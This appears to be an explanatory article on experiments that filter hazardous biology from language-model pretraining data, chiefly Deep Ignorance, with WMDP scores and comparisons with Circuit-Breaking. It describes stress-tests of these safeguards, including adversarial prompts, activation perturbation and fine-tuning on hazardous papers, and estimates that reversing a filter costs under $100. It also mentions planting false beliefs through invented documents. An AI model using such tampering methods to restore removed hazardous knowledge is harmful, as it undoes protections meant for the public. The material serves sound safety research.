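# Experiments on language models pretrained without hazardous text

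## How filtered and unfiltered models are compared

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can remove text about weapons or other dangerous subjects from a model's initial training data. Researchers call this pretraining data filtering. The idea is that a model cannot reveal knowledge it never acquired, however a user phrases the request. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups tested this idea by training models with and without such text and measuring the difference.

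### Pretraining, and why removal afterwards fails

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting them. The model works through a corpus, a very large collection of text taken mostly from the web, and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For leading systems, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which further training turns into a usable assistant.

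Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage called annealing, or midtraining. They raise the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the weights, and then let it fall again. Throughout this stage, they train the model on a selected mixture with more science and more worked questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of annealing text, about 30 percent of which was academic. A filter has to cover both stages because the second, though small, has a high concentration of the kind of text that experimenters want to remove.

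The alternative to filtering is to leave the training data unchanged and deal with dangerous knowledge after training. Developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users routinely find prompts that get around the refusals. A more ambitious approach, unlearning, changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published an unlearning method that cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on weapons-related biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, where blind guessing gives 25. They did only slightly better than chance when they looked for the missing answers in the model's internal activity.

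Fine-tuning, which means further training on a modest amount of new text, is a harsher test. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to make models resist it and found that attackers could undo the existing techniques within several hundred training steps, often fewer. A model could hardly learn virology from nothing in so few steps, so most of the knowledge was presumably still there and the unlearning had only hidden it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. This is a serious problem for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can prevent users from fine-tuning their own copies.

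### The paired experiment

The experiments compare filtered models with an unfiltered baseline, which is a model of the same design and training length whose corpus kept the text in question. Without this baseline, a filtered model's poor performance on virology questions could be due to the filter, or to the model being small and knowing little about any subject. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs of models at the AI company Anthropic for *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. O'Brien and colleagues compared several filtered models with one baseline, all with 6.9 billion parameters.

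Because the two models differ only in their corpus, a large gap between them must come from the corpus. A small gap can come from chance, since training starts from random weights and takes the text in random order, so even two runs on identical text produce slightly different models. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, averaged three runs for each setting on small models. O'Brien and colleagues released one model for each filter setting, so a difference of about a point between two of them on a general test may be noise.

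Experimenters train the filtered and unfiltered models for the same length. If a filter removes a tenth of the corpus and a model makes a single pass through the rest, it gets a tenth less training. Its lower scores then reflect both the missing subject and less training overall. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both corpora held the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues had their filtered models start a second pass through the remaining text and continue until the token counts matched.

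The comparison also depends on what replaces the removed documents. If recipes replace virology papers, the filtered model sees less scientific text overall, and a drop in its biology score is weak evidence of the effect of removing those particular papers. For one of their filters, O'Brien and colleagues guarded against this during annealing by replacing the removed documents with others that contained suspicious keywords but that a trained classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same.

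When filtered and unfiltered models are trained for the same length of time, the filtered model sees more text on the remaining subjects, because other text replaces what was removed. Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles from Wikipedia, trained all their models for the same number of steps, and found that the filtered models predicted text on general subjects better than the baseline did. They did better because they had trained on more text about those subjects, not because filtering had made them better at learning. The comparison is fair, since a developer with a fixed amount of compute would get the same benefit, but this benefit usually contributes slightly to findings that filtering does not reduce general performance.

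Experimenters call the subject that the model should not learn the forget domain, and everything it should still learn the retain domain. A good filter makes the model as weak as possible in the forget domain while keeping it level with the unfiltered baseline in the retain domain. Experimenters choose where to draw the line between the two. Rathi and Radford put medicine in the forget domain and biology in the retain domain, while Shilov and colleagues did the reverse. In both cases, the sciences closest to the forget domain are the hardest part of the retain domain to protect. For example, a paper on a dangerous virus also contains some ordinary cell biology, so a filter that discards the paper removes that biology too.

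### WMDP and MMLU

The usual test for the forget domain is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Li and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and a number of universities, built it with specialist consultants at a cost of more than $200,000. The total number of questions differs between versions of the paper (4,157 in one of them). O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part, which has 1,273 questions.

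Because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous, Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the hazardous kind. Research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, for instance, is a precursor to designing new ones. Many of the questions look innocent. One asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question revealed anything sensitive, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against United States export controls.

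Li and colleagues read the scores in a lopsided way. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A model with a high score may still be harmless, because building a weapon also takes the ability to put many facts together in the right order. They had some evidence that the stand-in works, too: they held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. (The test has known flaws, among them questions whose wording gives away the answer.)

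Most of the experiments test the retain domain with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, from law and philosophy to college biology. Its average can hide the damage that matters most here. If a filter lowered a model's score by ten points in each of two biology subjects and changed nothing elsewhere, the average over 57 equally weighted subjects would fall by about a third of a point. O'Brien and colleagues therefore reported high-school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects furthest from their filter. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because those subjects overlap with WMDP.

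### Reading the scores

Blind guessing on four-option questions is right 25 percent of the time, which is called the chance level. Raw accuracy is misleading because a model that scores 25 percent has shown no knowledge. Scores also vary by luck. On a test of 1,273 questions, a blind guesser would score between roughly 22.6 and 27.4 percent 19 times out of 20.

Chen and colleagues handle this by counting only the part of a score that lies above chance. With accuracies in percent, the share of the baseline's performance that a filtered model keeps is

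(accuracy − 25) / (baseline accuracy − 25)

In a hypothetical case where chance is 25, the baseline scores 45 and the filtered model scores 33. The filtered model keeps (33 − 25) / (45 − 25) = 8/20, or 40 percent, of the baseline's above-chance performance, and loses 60 percent. The raw drop is 12 points. The formula needs some caution when the baseline is weak. If the baseline scored only 29, a two-point drop would count as losing half of the above-chance performance.

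Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that a model can compare the options, rule some out, or favour the longest, and so score above chance on a subject it does not know. In a cloze test, the experimenters give the model only the question, compute the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, and count the most probable one as its choice. O'Brien and colleagues corrected for length, since a longer answer is less probable merely for having more words. They also dropped 197 biology questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers.

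Cloze tests also suit base models because a poor score on a lettered multiple-choice test can mean that the model has not learned how such tests work. Rathi and Radford found that their models scored 23 percent on held-out multiple-choice questions before any practice with the format, and 66 percent after training on 122,000 examples.

### Loss and compute slowdown

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, so it doesn't require test questions. It is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A filtered model should have a higher loss than an unfiltered one on text from the forget domain, and about the same loss on everything else.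 Loss can show differences between models that are far too small to pass an exam, so the experiments on the smallest models rely on it.

It is hard to judge whether a rise in loss from 2.5 to 2.8 is large. As Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the last, so the significance of a gap depends on how low the loss already is. Several groups therefore convert loss into compute, the amount of calculation that training uses.

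Rathi and Radford do it in three steps. They train unfiltered models of increasing size and plot the loss of each on medical text against the compute that went into it. They then take a filtered model, note its loss on the same text, and read off the curve how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally badly. The compute slowdown compares the two amounts:

compute slowdown = compute of the filtered model / compute of an unfiltered model with the same forget-domain loss

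If the filtered model took 1,000 units of compute and an unfiltered one reaches the same loss after 10, the slowdown is 100. (The appendix to their paper prints the fraction the other way up, as the share of compute needed; the "times" figures that they report are its inverse.)

Slowdowns can look dramatic because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. For example, if loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an invented exponent), a loss 10 percent higher would correspond to a slowdown of about 6.7, and one 20 percent higher to about 38. A slowdown measures how far the filtered model is behind the baseline on the forget domain, but it doesn't estimate how much further training on the removed subject an attacker would need to recover the baseline's performance. Experimenters have to measure that separately.

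Roland and colleagues use a related measure, the compute ratio, which compares a model with earlier points in the training of a single baseline. A ratio of 0.25 means that the model predicts a text only as well as the baseline did a quarter of the way through training. This corresponds loosely to a slowdown of 4, but the two measures are not interchangeable, because a large model stopped early differs from a smaller model that finished training.

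### Why the experiments use stand-ins and small models

Each new version of a filter needs a new pretraining run, whereas unlearning can start from a finished model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and few organisations would pay that twice to measure a filter's effect. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract, and each full run took about five days on 128 high-end chips. Some leading developers have said that they filter their own corpora, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

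Small models have no dangerous ability to remove. If the baseline cannot help anyone build a weapon, a filtered model's inability to do so shows nothing about the filtering. Rathi and Radford give this as their reason for filtering medicine instead. In early trials on ordinary web text, even their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did poorly on the relevant medical tests. They switched to a selection of educational web pages to give the models enough biomedical text, but still only the largest models knew enough medicine for multiple-choice questions to be informative. Shilov and colleagues judged their largest model, with 254 million parameters, too small for meaningful results on WMDP and relied on loss instead. O'Brien and colleagues worked at a scale where WMDP is informative, and trained their baseline just far enough to answer half of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

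## Deep Ignorance: biology knowledge in 6.9-billion-parameter models

O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. They published a revised version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters, while other open studies of pretraining filters from the same period used models with fewer than 2 billion.

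### The corpus and the two filters

Deep Ignorance pretrained its models on 410 million documents from DCLM, a public collection of English web pages. The annealing mixture held another 89 million documents. Half of its tokens came from web pages not used in pretraining, 23 percent from scientific papers on the search service Semantic Scholar, 17 percent from worked tasks in the Flan collection, and most of the rest from Wikipedia. The mixture included more science than the recipe it was based on, to raise the baseline's WMDP score.

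Building the filter required examples of the text to be removed. Along with the WMDP test, Li and colleagues had released 24,453 papers on the biology it covers and 66,360 papers on general biology. The first, hazardous set includes papers that the question writers drew on, so the filter was fitted to the test's own sources, which is a favourable case. A developer worried about a subject with no such collection would first have to assemble one.

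O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract specialised terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers, and then to check that each term, taken on its own, was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178. Many are obscure, such as the names of virus families and laboratory cell lines, but the list also includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells". A document with two or more listed terms is flagged.

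The strong filter removes every flagged document. It took out 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents.

The weak filter adds a second check, but only during annealing. A classifier reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it contains the hazardous biology. The team built the classifier by training ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that classifies text, on 198,184 labelled documents. Almost all the labelled hazardous examples were research papers, but the same knowledge can appear in other forms, so the team had a Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles and added these to the training set. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and the filter removes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, or about 1 percent. This threshold is very cautious, and the weak filter removed 4.96 percent of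 the annealing documents.

The name "weak filter" is a little misleading, because the weak and strong filters use the same keyword list in pretraining, which supplies 500 of the 550 billion tokens. The two filtered models differ only in the annealing text.

### What the filters threw out

The keyword list caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in held-out tests, but it also flagged many harmless ones. When the test set consisted of labelled papers and their rewritten versions, 58 percent of the flagged documents were hazardous. That share fell to 44 percent when the team added web pages.

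The hazardous share of the documents that the keyword list flags must be even lower in the real corpus, because hazardous documents made up about a third of the test set and are far rarer on the web. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure this share, which would require labeling a great many web pages, but the filter for another of their models allows a rough estimate. This "extra weak" filter raised the classifier's threshold from about 1 percent to 50 percent, so it removed a document only if the classifier rated some part of it as more likely hazardous than not. It removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents. If the classifier is roughly right, about eight in nine of the web documents that the keyword list discarded were harmless.

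The weak filter removed some harmless documents, including a news report on oil prices that mentioned Covid and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. It also removed ordinary medical research, such as a review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease and a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B. The team accepted these losses because they thought missing a hazardous document was worse than removing a harmless one.

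Most of the documents that the filters removed from the annealing mixture were scientific papers. The strong filter removed about 8.3 million documents from the mixture, which held 31 million papers, so by a rough estimate it may have removed a fifth of the papers. The filtered model's results on tests of general ability have to be judged with that loss in mind.

### The cost in compute

Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training. Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The most thorough filter, which used the classifier to check flagged documents in both stages, took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83 percent as much. The weak filter took 0.61 percent, because it didn't use the classifier on the pretraining corpus. These figures leave out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors and needs little computation. The whole filtering run took about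 a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

About half of the 0.83 percent went to rewriting papers as training material for the classifier, which a developer has to do only once. Running the classifier over the flagged documents accounted for less than a third. That part grows with the size of the corpus but not the model, so the share would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text. The figure doesn't include the expert work that went into the labelled papers, which O'Brien and colleagues got free from the WMDP project.

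### Scores

The team tested the models on two cut-down versions of the WMDP biology questions. One has 868 multiple-choice questions and excludes any that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions in cloze form. The team measured general ability with MMLU and three other tests. PIQA asks about everyday physical situations, LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag asks which continuation of a described situation is plausible.

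O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with Circuit-Breaking, which they chose as the best treatment for a finished model. Circuit-Breaking trains small add-ons to the model to keep its internal activity on harmless text the same as before and make its activity on hazardous text unrelated to what it used to be. A tougher variant, called latent adversarial training, also disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted knowledge, and trains the model to withstand this. They applied both versions to the unfiltered baseline.

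The model card for the baseline, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists the scores of all these models. They are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Chance | Baseline | Weak filter | Strong filter | Circuit-Breaking | Circuit-Breaking, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, 868 multiple-choice questions | 25 | 42.97 | 33.99 | 35.37 | 29.49 | 27.42 |
| WMDP biology, 1,076 cloze questions | 25 | 36.34 | 26.77 | 24.44 | 29.09 | 24.44 |
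| MMLU, all subjects | 25 | 44.92 | 44.82 | 43.21 | 43.61 | 42.73 |
| PIQA | 50 | 76.44 | 76.88 | 75.73 | 76.50 | 76.22 |
| LAMBADA | near 0 | 47.08 | 54.05 | 47.29 | 45.84 | 51.85 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 55.75 | 55.78 | 55.90 | 50.50 | 54.92 |

On the cloze questions, both filtered models score within the range expected from random guessing on a test of this length, roughly 22 to 28 percent. The baseline scores 36.34 percent, well above that range.

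Filtering lowered multiple-choice scores much less than cloze scores. The weak filter's model keeps half of the baseline's above-chance performance, and the strong filter's model keeps 58 percent. Some of this may be skill at ruling out wrong options rather than knowledge of biology, but neither model's score is close to what guessing would produce. O'Brien and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that filtering brought WMDP scores to near-random chance, which is true only of the cloze questions. The strong filter removed more text than the weak one, yet its model scored 1.4 points higher on the multiple-choice questions. With 868 questions, a gap that small could easily be random variation.

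Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. The filters might have removed exam-like text along with the biology, so O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline and the weak filter's model on a further 98,764 multiple-choice items on other subjects. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

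### How much filtering was enough

The team trained two more models in which the classifier also checked the flagged documents during pretraining. Their cloze scores were 25.74 and 25.19, again at chance, and their multiple-choice scores were 35.25 and 36.75. The hazardous-biology scores therefore varied little across the four combinations of strong and weak filtering.

The extra weak filter had a little over half the effect of the strictest filters, which removed several times as many documents. It removed about 1 percent of the pretraining documents and 2 percent of the annealing documents. According to EleutherAI, the model trained with it scored 38.02 on the multiple-choice questions and 29.37 on the cloze questions. Most of the relevant knowledge seems to be in a small set of easily identified documents. The rest is spread thinly over text that a classifier rates as probably harmless,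 and the team had to discard a lot of ordinary biology text to remove it.

The baseline appears to have learned nearly all of the biology that the cloze test measures from general web pages, before annealing. It scored 36.06 on the cloze questions after pretraining and 36.34 after annealing, so the 25 billion annealing tokens of papers, Wikipedia and worked tasks added almost nothing to that score. Its multiple-choice score rose from 38.25 to 42.97, perhaps because the worked tasks also taught it how to handle such questions. A developer who filtered only scientific papers would therefore probably miss most of the knowledge, at least of the kind in WMDP. EleutherAI released no model with filtered pretraining and unfiltered annealing, so it is unclear whether science-heavy annealing would have restored the filtered knowledge.

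### Filtering against Circuit-Breaking

Circuit-Breaking did clearly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, where lower scores are better. It scored 29.49 and 27.42, against 33.99 and 35.37 for the filtered models, and the adversarial version scored at chance.

On the cloze questions the order partly reverses. Both filtered models beat plain Circuit-Breaking. The adversarial version of Circuit-Breaking ties the strong filter at 24.44 and slightly beats the weak one, though all three score no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as the best method overall on cloze questions, but it would be fairer to call it a tie with the adversarial version.

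Filtering has somewhat milder side effects than Circuit-Breaking. Plain Circuit-Breaking lowered the baseline's score on HellaSwag, a benchmark unrelated to biology, by more than five points, and the adversarial version lowered its MMLU score by 2.2 points. The weak filter barely lowered either score. The strong filter's loss on MMLU was between those of the two Circuit-Breaking models.

A developer can also combine filtering with Circuit-Breaking. Adding plain Circuit-Breaking to the strong filter brought the multiple-choice score to 25.00, but MMLU fell to 39.45 and HellaSwag to 48.03, the largest drops in general performance of any model in the set. Adding the adversarial version to the weak filter preserved general performance much better, with MMLU at 43.52 and HellaSwag slightly above the baseline. That model scored 29.95 on the multiple-choice questions and 23.88 on cloze.

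Circuit-Breaking suppresses the WMDP answers at least as well as filtering and works on a finished model, so these scores alone give little reason to do a new pretraining run. The argument for filtering is that it better resists attempts to restore the knowledge by further training.

### How large a loss the tests could detect

The abstract of *Deep Ignorance* reports "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". The strength of this evidence depends on how small a loss the tests could detect.

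Take luck in the choice of questions first. MMLU has about 14,000 questions. If two equally able models each score around 45 percent, the gap between them will exceed about 1.2 points only one time in twenty. The same calculation gives about 1.4 points for HellaSwag, 1.9 for LAMBADA and 2.8 for PIQA. (It treats the models' answers as independent. Models trained on mostly the same text share many mistakes, so the true thresholds are somewhat lower.)

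By this standard, the weak filter did no visible harm, but the model trained with the strong filter lost 1.71 points on MMLU, about 9 percent of the baseline's above-chance performance. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge "slight regressions in MMLU" for the strong filter in their summary, but the abstract's wording fits the weak filter better.

The scores also vary for reasons other than luck in the questions. For its check on multiple-choice practice, Deep Ignorance gives starting scores for the baseline and the weak filter's model that should match those in the main results. The filtered model's scores nearly do, but the baseline has 45.70 on MMLU instead of 44.92, and 51.87 on LAMBADA instead of 47.08. With these numbers, the weak filter's loss on MMLU grows from 0.1 to about 1 point, and its gain on LAMBADA shrinks from 7 points to 2. Together, the two sets of scores suggest that the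 weak filter lowered the MMLU score by somewhere between zero and one point.

LAMBADA is a poor guide to the effects of filtering because its scores vary so much with the training mixture. The baseline's score fell from 63.03 before annealing to 47.08 afterwards, a drop of 16 points that had nothing to do with filtering. LAMBADA also dominates the average of the four general tests. The weak filter's model appears to beat the baseline by 1.8 points on that average, but the difference is 0.1 points when LAMBADA is excluded.

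All five filtered models, including the extra weak one, scored 0.1 to 1.8 points below the baseline on MMLU. This suggests that filtering slightly lowers MMLU scores, but the evidence is weaker than five independent comparisons would be. All five models are compared with the same baseline, so a baseline that scored high by chance would produce the same pattern.

### What the biology scores show

The word "unrelated" in the abstract matters too, because the general tests mostly cover subjects that the filters hardly touched. PIQA and HellaSwag, for example, are about everyday life. Any damage should show up in ordinary biology and medicine.

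Deep Ignorance reports the MMLU result for high-school and college biology separately from the result for the 53 more distant subjects. It shows both as bars in a chart without printed numbers and describes the effects of filtering on general ability as minor. Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining work, has since said that the filtered model's biology score did not drop notably.

However, MMLU has only 454 high-school and college biology questions, so two equally able models could easily differ by six points through luck. For a baseline that gets about half of the questions right, six points is a quarter of its above-chance performance. The result therefore rules out a collapse in school-level biology knowledge, but the test might not have shown a difference if filtering had removed a fifth of that knowledge.

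Any loss of medical knowledge would be even harder to see. The 53 remaining subjects include anatomy, nutrition, clinical knowledge and two sets of questions on medicine, alongside law, history and philosophy. The filters removed papers on hepatitis and Crohn's disease, so one would expect a loss in the medical subjects, but averaging over all 53 would dilute it. The experiment also has no test of biology beyond college level. Removing a fifth of the research papers from the annealing mixture could matter a good deal to a working biologist without affecting scores on an undergraduate exam.

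O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text did so little harm, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The finding of little harm is well supported for general knowledge, but their tests are too coarse to show whether it holds for the sciences next to the forget domain.

### Replacing what the filter removes

The model trained with the weak filter performed better than the one trained with the strong filter, possibly because of differences in replacement text. For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed annealing documents with text that had been flagged but then cleared, which included a lot of harmless biology and medicine. They didn't do this for the strong filter, which by design removes everything the keyword list flags.

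O'Brien has since called the choice of replacement text subtle but important, and said that replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology made up for most of the loss in harmless knowledge. That implies there was a loss, which the abstract's "no observed degradation" does not convey.

The scores from before and after annealing fit this account. After pretraining with the keyword filter, the model scored 43.46 on MMLU, slightly above the unfiltered model's 42.80, so removing 8.42 percent of the web documents had not lowered MMLU performance by that point. Annealing then raised the unfiltered model's score by 2.1 points and that of the weak filter's model by 1.4, but the score of the strong filter's model fell by 0.3. Its loss on MMLU therefore arose in the last 50 billion tokens, when it was trained on much less science than the other two models.

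The replacement text may not be the reason for the weak filter's better score. The weak filter also removed only about half as many annealing documents, which alone might account for the difference. Separating the two effects would require two models trained with the same filter, one with biology text as the replacement and the other with ordinary web pages. EleutherAI's 18 released models include no such pair.

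Relying on replacement also limits what a developer can filter. It works here because there is plenty of harmless biology text to replace the hazardous text, and because a classifier can tell the two apart well enough. In a narrow field where nearly all the good text is hazardous, a developer would have little to replace it with.

### Limits of the experiment

All the models have the same size and architecture, and each filter setting has one training run. The experiment can show that filtering worked at 6.9 billion parameters, but not whether the effect would be larger or smaller at other sizes.

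None of the models were instruction-tuned to act as assistants, and EleutherAI warns that they do not follow instructions and often repeat themselves. The experiment therefore measures recall of facts in test questions, not how well a model could help someone with a laboratory procedure. The models also work only with English text, so the experiment did not cover images and diagrams, which carry a good deal of laboratory knowledge.

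Stopping the baseline's training once it could answer half of the WMDP biology questions saved money for the filtered models but left the baseline well behind other models of its size. The baseline scored 52.79 percent on the full set, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has about 8 billion parameters, scored 72.43 percent. On the cloze questions, the baseline scored 36.34 percent and the Llama model scored 46.28 percent, almost twice as far above chance.

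The filters had to suppress only about half as much knowledge as a well-trained model of similar size would have had, which makes the chance-level cloze scores easier to reach. The keyword list missed about 2 percent of the hazardous test documents. Longer training on a larger corpus would expose a model to more of the hazardous text that the filters miss, and to more harmless text from which it might piece together the same facts. At 550 billion tokens, this material wasn't enough to raise the cloze score above chance. Leading developers train on many times more text, and O'Brien and colleagues had no model that could show whether the score would rise at that scale.

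## Deep Ignorance: is the knowledge absent or only hidden?

A model can fail a test of hazardous biology because its weights lack the facts, or because later training keeps facts it has learned out of its answers. A low score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Circuit-Breaking lowered WMDP scores to about the same level as filtering did, but it was applied to a baseline model that had already learned the biology.

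O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried several ways to raise their finished models' scores. If the knowledge is only hidden, a small intervention should bring it back, even one that contains no biology, but if it is absent, it has to come from outside the model. They cite a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities, and that a little training on a relevant task restores them.

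### Prompts and internal activity

The simplest attempt to draw out any hidden knowledge does not change the model's weights. The team put 16 other questions with their correct answers before each test question, to show the model what sort of answer to give. The filtered models still scored lower than the baseline, though higher than the Circuit-Breaking models. In a second attempt, a program searched for a string of text that would raise scores on any question it was attached to. The filtered models resisted this better than the Circuit-Breaking models on average.

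The team also disturbed the models' internal activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They used 32 separate questions to find a disturbance that made a model answer correctly, then applied it during the test. The disturbance was "surprisingly effective" against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions but failed on cloze questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology.

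This is plausible, because such tricks work on WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the full set of biology questions right. Three language models scored between 50 and 55 percent when the team showed them only the options and not the questions. On the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly, the model trained with the strong filter scored 49 percent and the one trained with the weak filter scored 57 percent, although the filters had removed most of the relevant biology from their training text. The main test leaves out those 405 questions but keeps any that at least one of the three models guessed wrong, so guessing probably still helps somewhat.

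A less reassuring explanation, which the experiment can't rule out, is that the model retains faint traces of the biology. Such a model might pick the right answer from four options but not assign it the highest probability in a cloze test.

### Further training on harmless text

Training on harmless text is a cleaner test of whether the knowledge is only hidden. The team fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for as long as it later trained them on hazardous biology text. Since the articles were not chosen for their biology, a large gain would have to come mostly from knowledge the model already had.

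The Circuit-Breaking models' scores quickly climbed back, so that method had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The filtered models' scores did not change. This is the best evidence in *Deep Ignorance* that the filtered models lack most of the knowledge the test measures.

Companies routinely fine-tune downloaded models on their own documents, which could accidentally restore the hazardous knowledge in a model protected by Circuit-Breaking. If the hazardous text was filtered out of the pretraining data instead, someone who wants to restore that knowledge has to find the text first.

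### Further training on the removed biology

In the heaviest attack, the team trained the models on WMDP's collection of hazardous papers. Each run went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and roughly 10,000 steps. The team did four runs per model, two that changed all the weights and two that trained only small add-ons. None of the ten earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues list for comparison had gone beyond 3,000 steps.

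Circuit-Breaking failed after a small part of this training, while the filtered models resisted it for much longer. Accounts differ on how much performance the filtered models eventually recovered. In a short post from the paper's release in August 2025, collected in O'Brien (2026), O'Brien wrote that performance can improve but "is still well below the no-filtering baseline". Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same experiment as showing that up to 10,000 steps recover the lost performance.

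The paper plots the scores as curves averaged over the four runs and prints no end values. The most useful numbers come from a model released separately, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-adversarial*, which is the strong filter's model after 6,500 steps of training on the biology papers, with all its weights free to change. These are its scores, in percent:

| Test | Strong filter, before | Strong filter, after 6,500 steps | Unfiltered baseline |
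|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, 868 multiple-choice questions | 34.56 | 43.43 | 42.97 |
| MMLU | 44.29 | 42.70 | 45.10 |

On multiple-choice questions, the data support Maiwald and colleagues. The filtered model caught up with the baseline after training on roughly 190 million tokens, about one three-thousandth of the text originally used to train it. Its MMLU score fell by 1.6 points.

EleutherAI picked this checkpoint because it had the highest score of the run, so luck probably raised its score. But even if luck added two points, the training closed about four fifths of the initial 8.4-point gap, which is hard to reconcile with "well below".

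O'Brien's wording may still describe the averaged curves fairly, since the two runs that trained only add-ons could have pulled the average down. The choice of baseline also matters. O'Brien and colleagues write that training on the biology papers improved every model's scores, so a baseline trained on the same papers would be harder to match than the untouched one in the table. For judging a safeguard, though, the best run matters more than the average, because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result.

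The team defines filtering as tamper-resistant if the model's WMDP score stays below the baseline after tampering. The released model doesn't meet that definition on multiple-choice questions. It has no published cloze score, so we don't know whether it could also produce the answers without seeing the options. The team hoped filtering would be enough against people with little good data, but never expected it to withstand an unlimited amount.

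Improvement after retraining on the papers does not show that the knowledge was hidden, because the papers contain it and a model that knew nothing of the subject would also improve. Retraining speed helps distinguish hidden knowledge from absent knowledge. Circuit-Breaking collapsed early, while the filtered models needed thousands of steps. But a model can also be slow to retrain for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a mathematical change to the weights of the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model left it 17.3 points lower after the same retraining.

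### What the attack costs

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run costs about $50 in rented computing, and say that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total for all four runs. If each run took 17 hours, one run would cost about $170 at the same rental price.

The lower figure fits the rest of the paper better. Pretraining took about 15,600 chip-hours for 550 billion tokens, so 305 million tokens would take a little under nine chip-hours at the same pace, or about $43. With either figure, computing is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues agree, saying that anyone who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly manage a few thousand more.

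The $50 covers the computing but not the papers, and "Deep Ignorance" suggests that the text could be the real obstacle for an attacker. It infers from WMDP's cost of over $200,000 that good fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert help.

The comparison with WMDP could overestimate or underestimate the cost of collecting dangerous text. The $200,000 also paid for the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so collecting papers alone might be far cheaper. On the other hand, an attacker has no ready-made reading list as well matched to the goal as WMDP's papers are to its questions, and truly dangerous text should be harder to collect than a harmless stand-in. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relation between the effort of collecting such text and the text's effect on a model is not well understood.

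### Teaching the model false biology

If leaving facts out makes a model harder to retrain, teaching it wrong facts might make it even harder. Researchers at Anthropic had some success changing a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, and O'Brien and colleagues later tried this on a larger scale.

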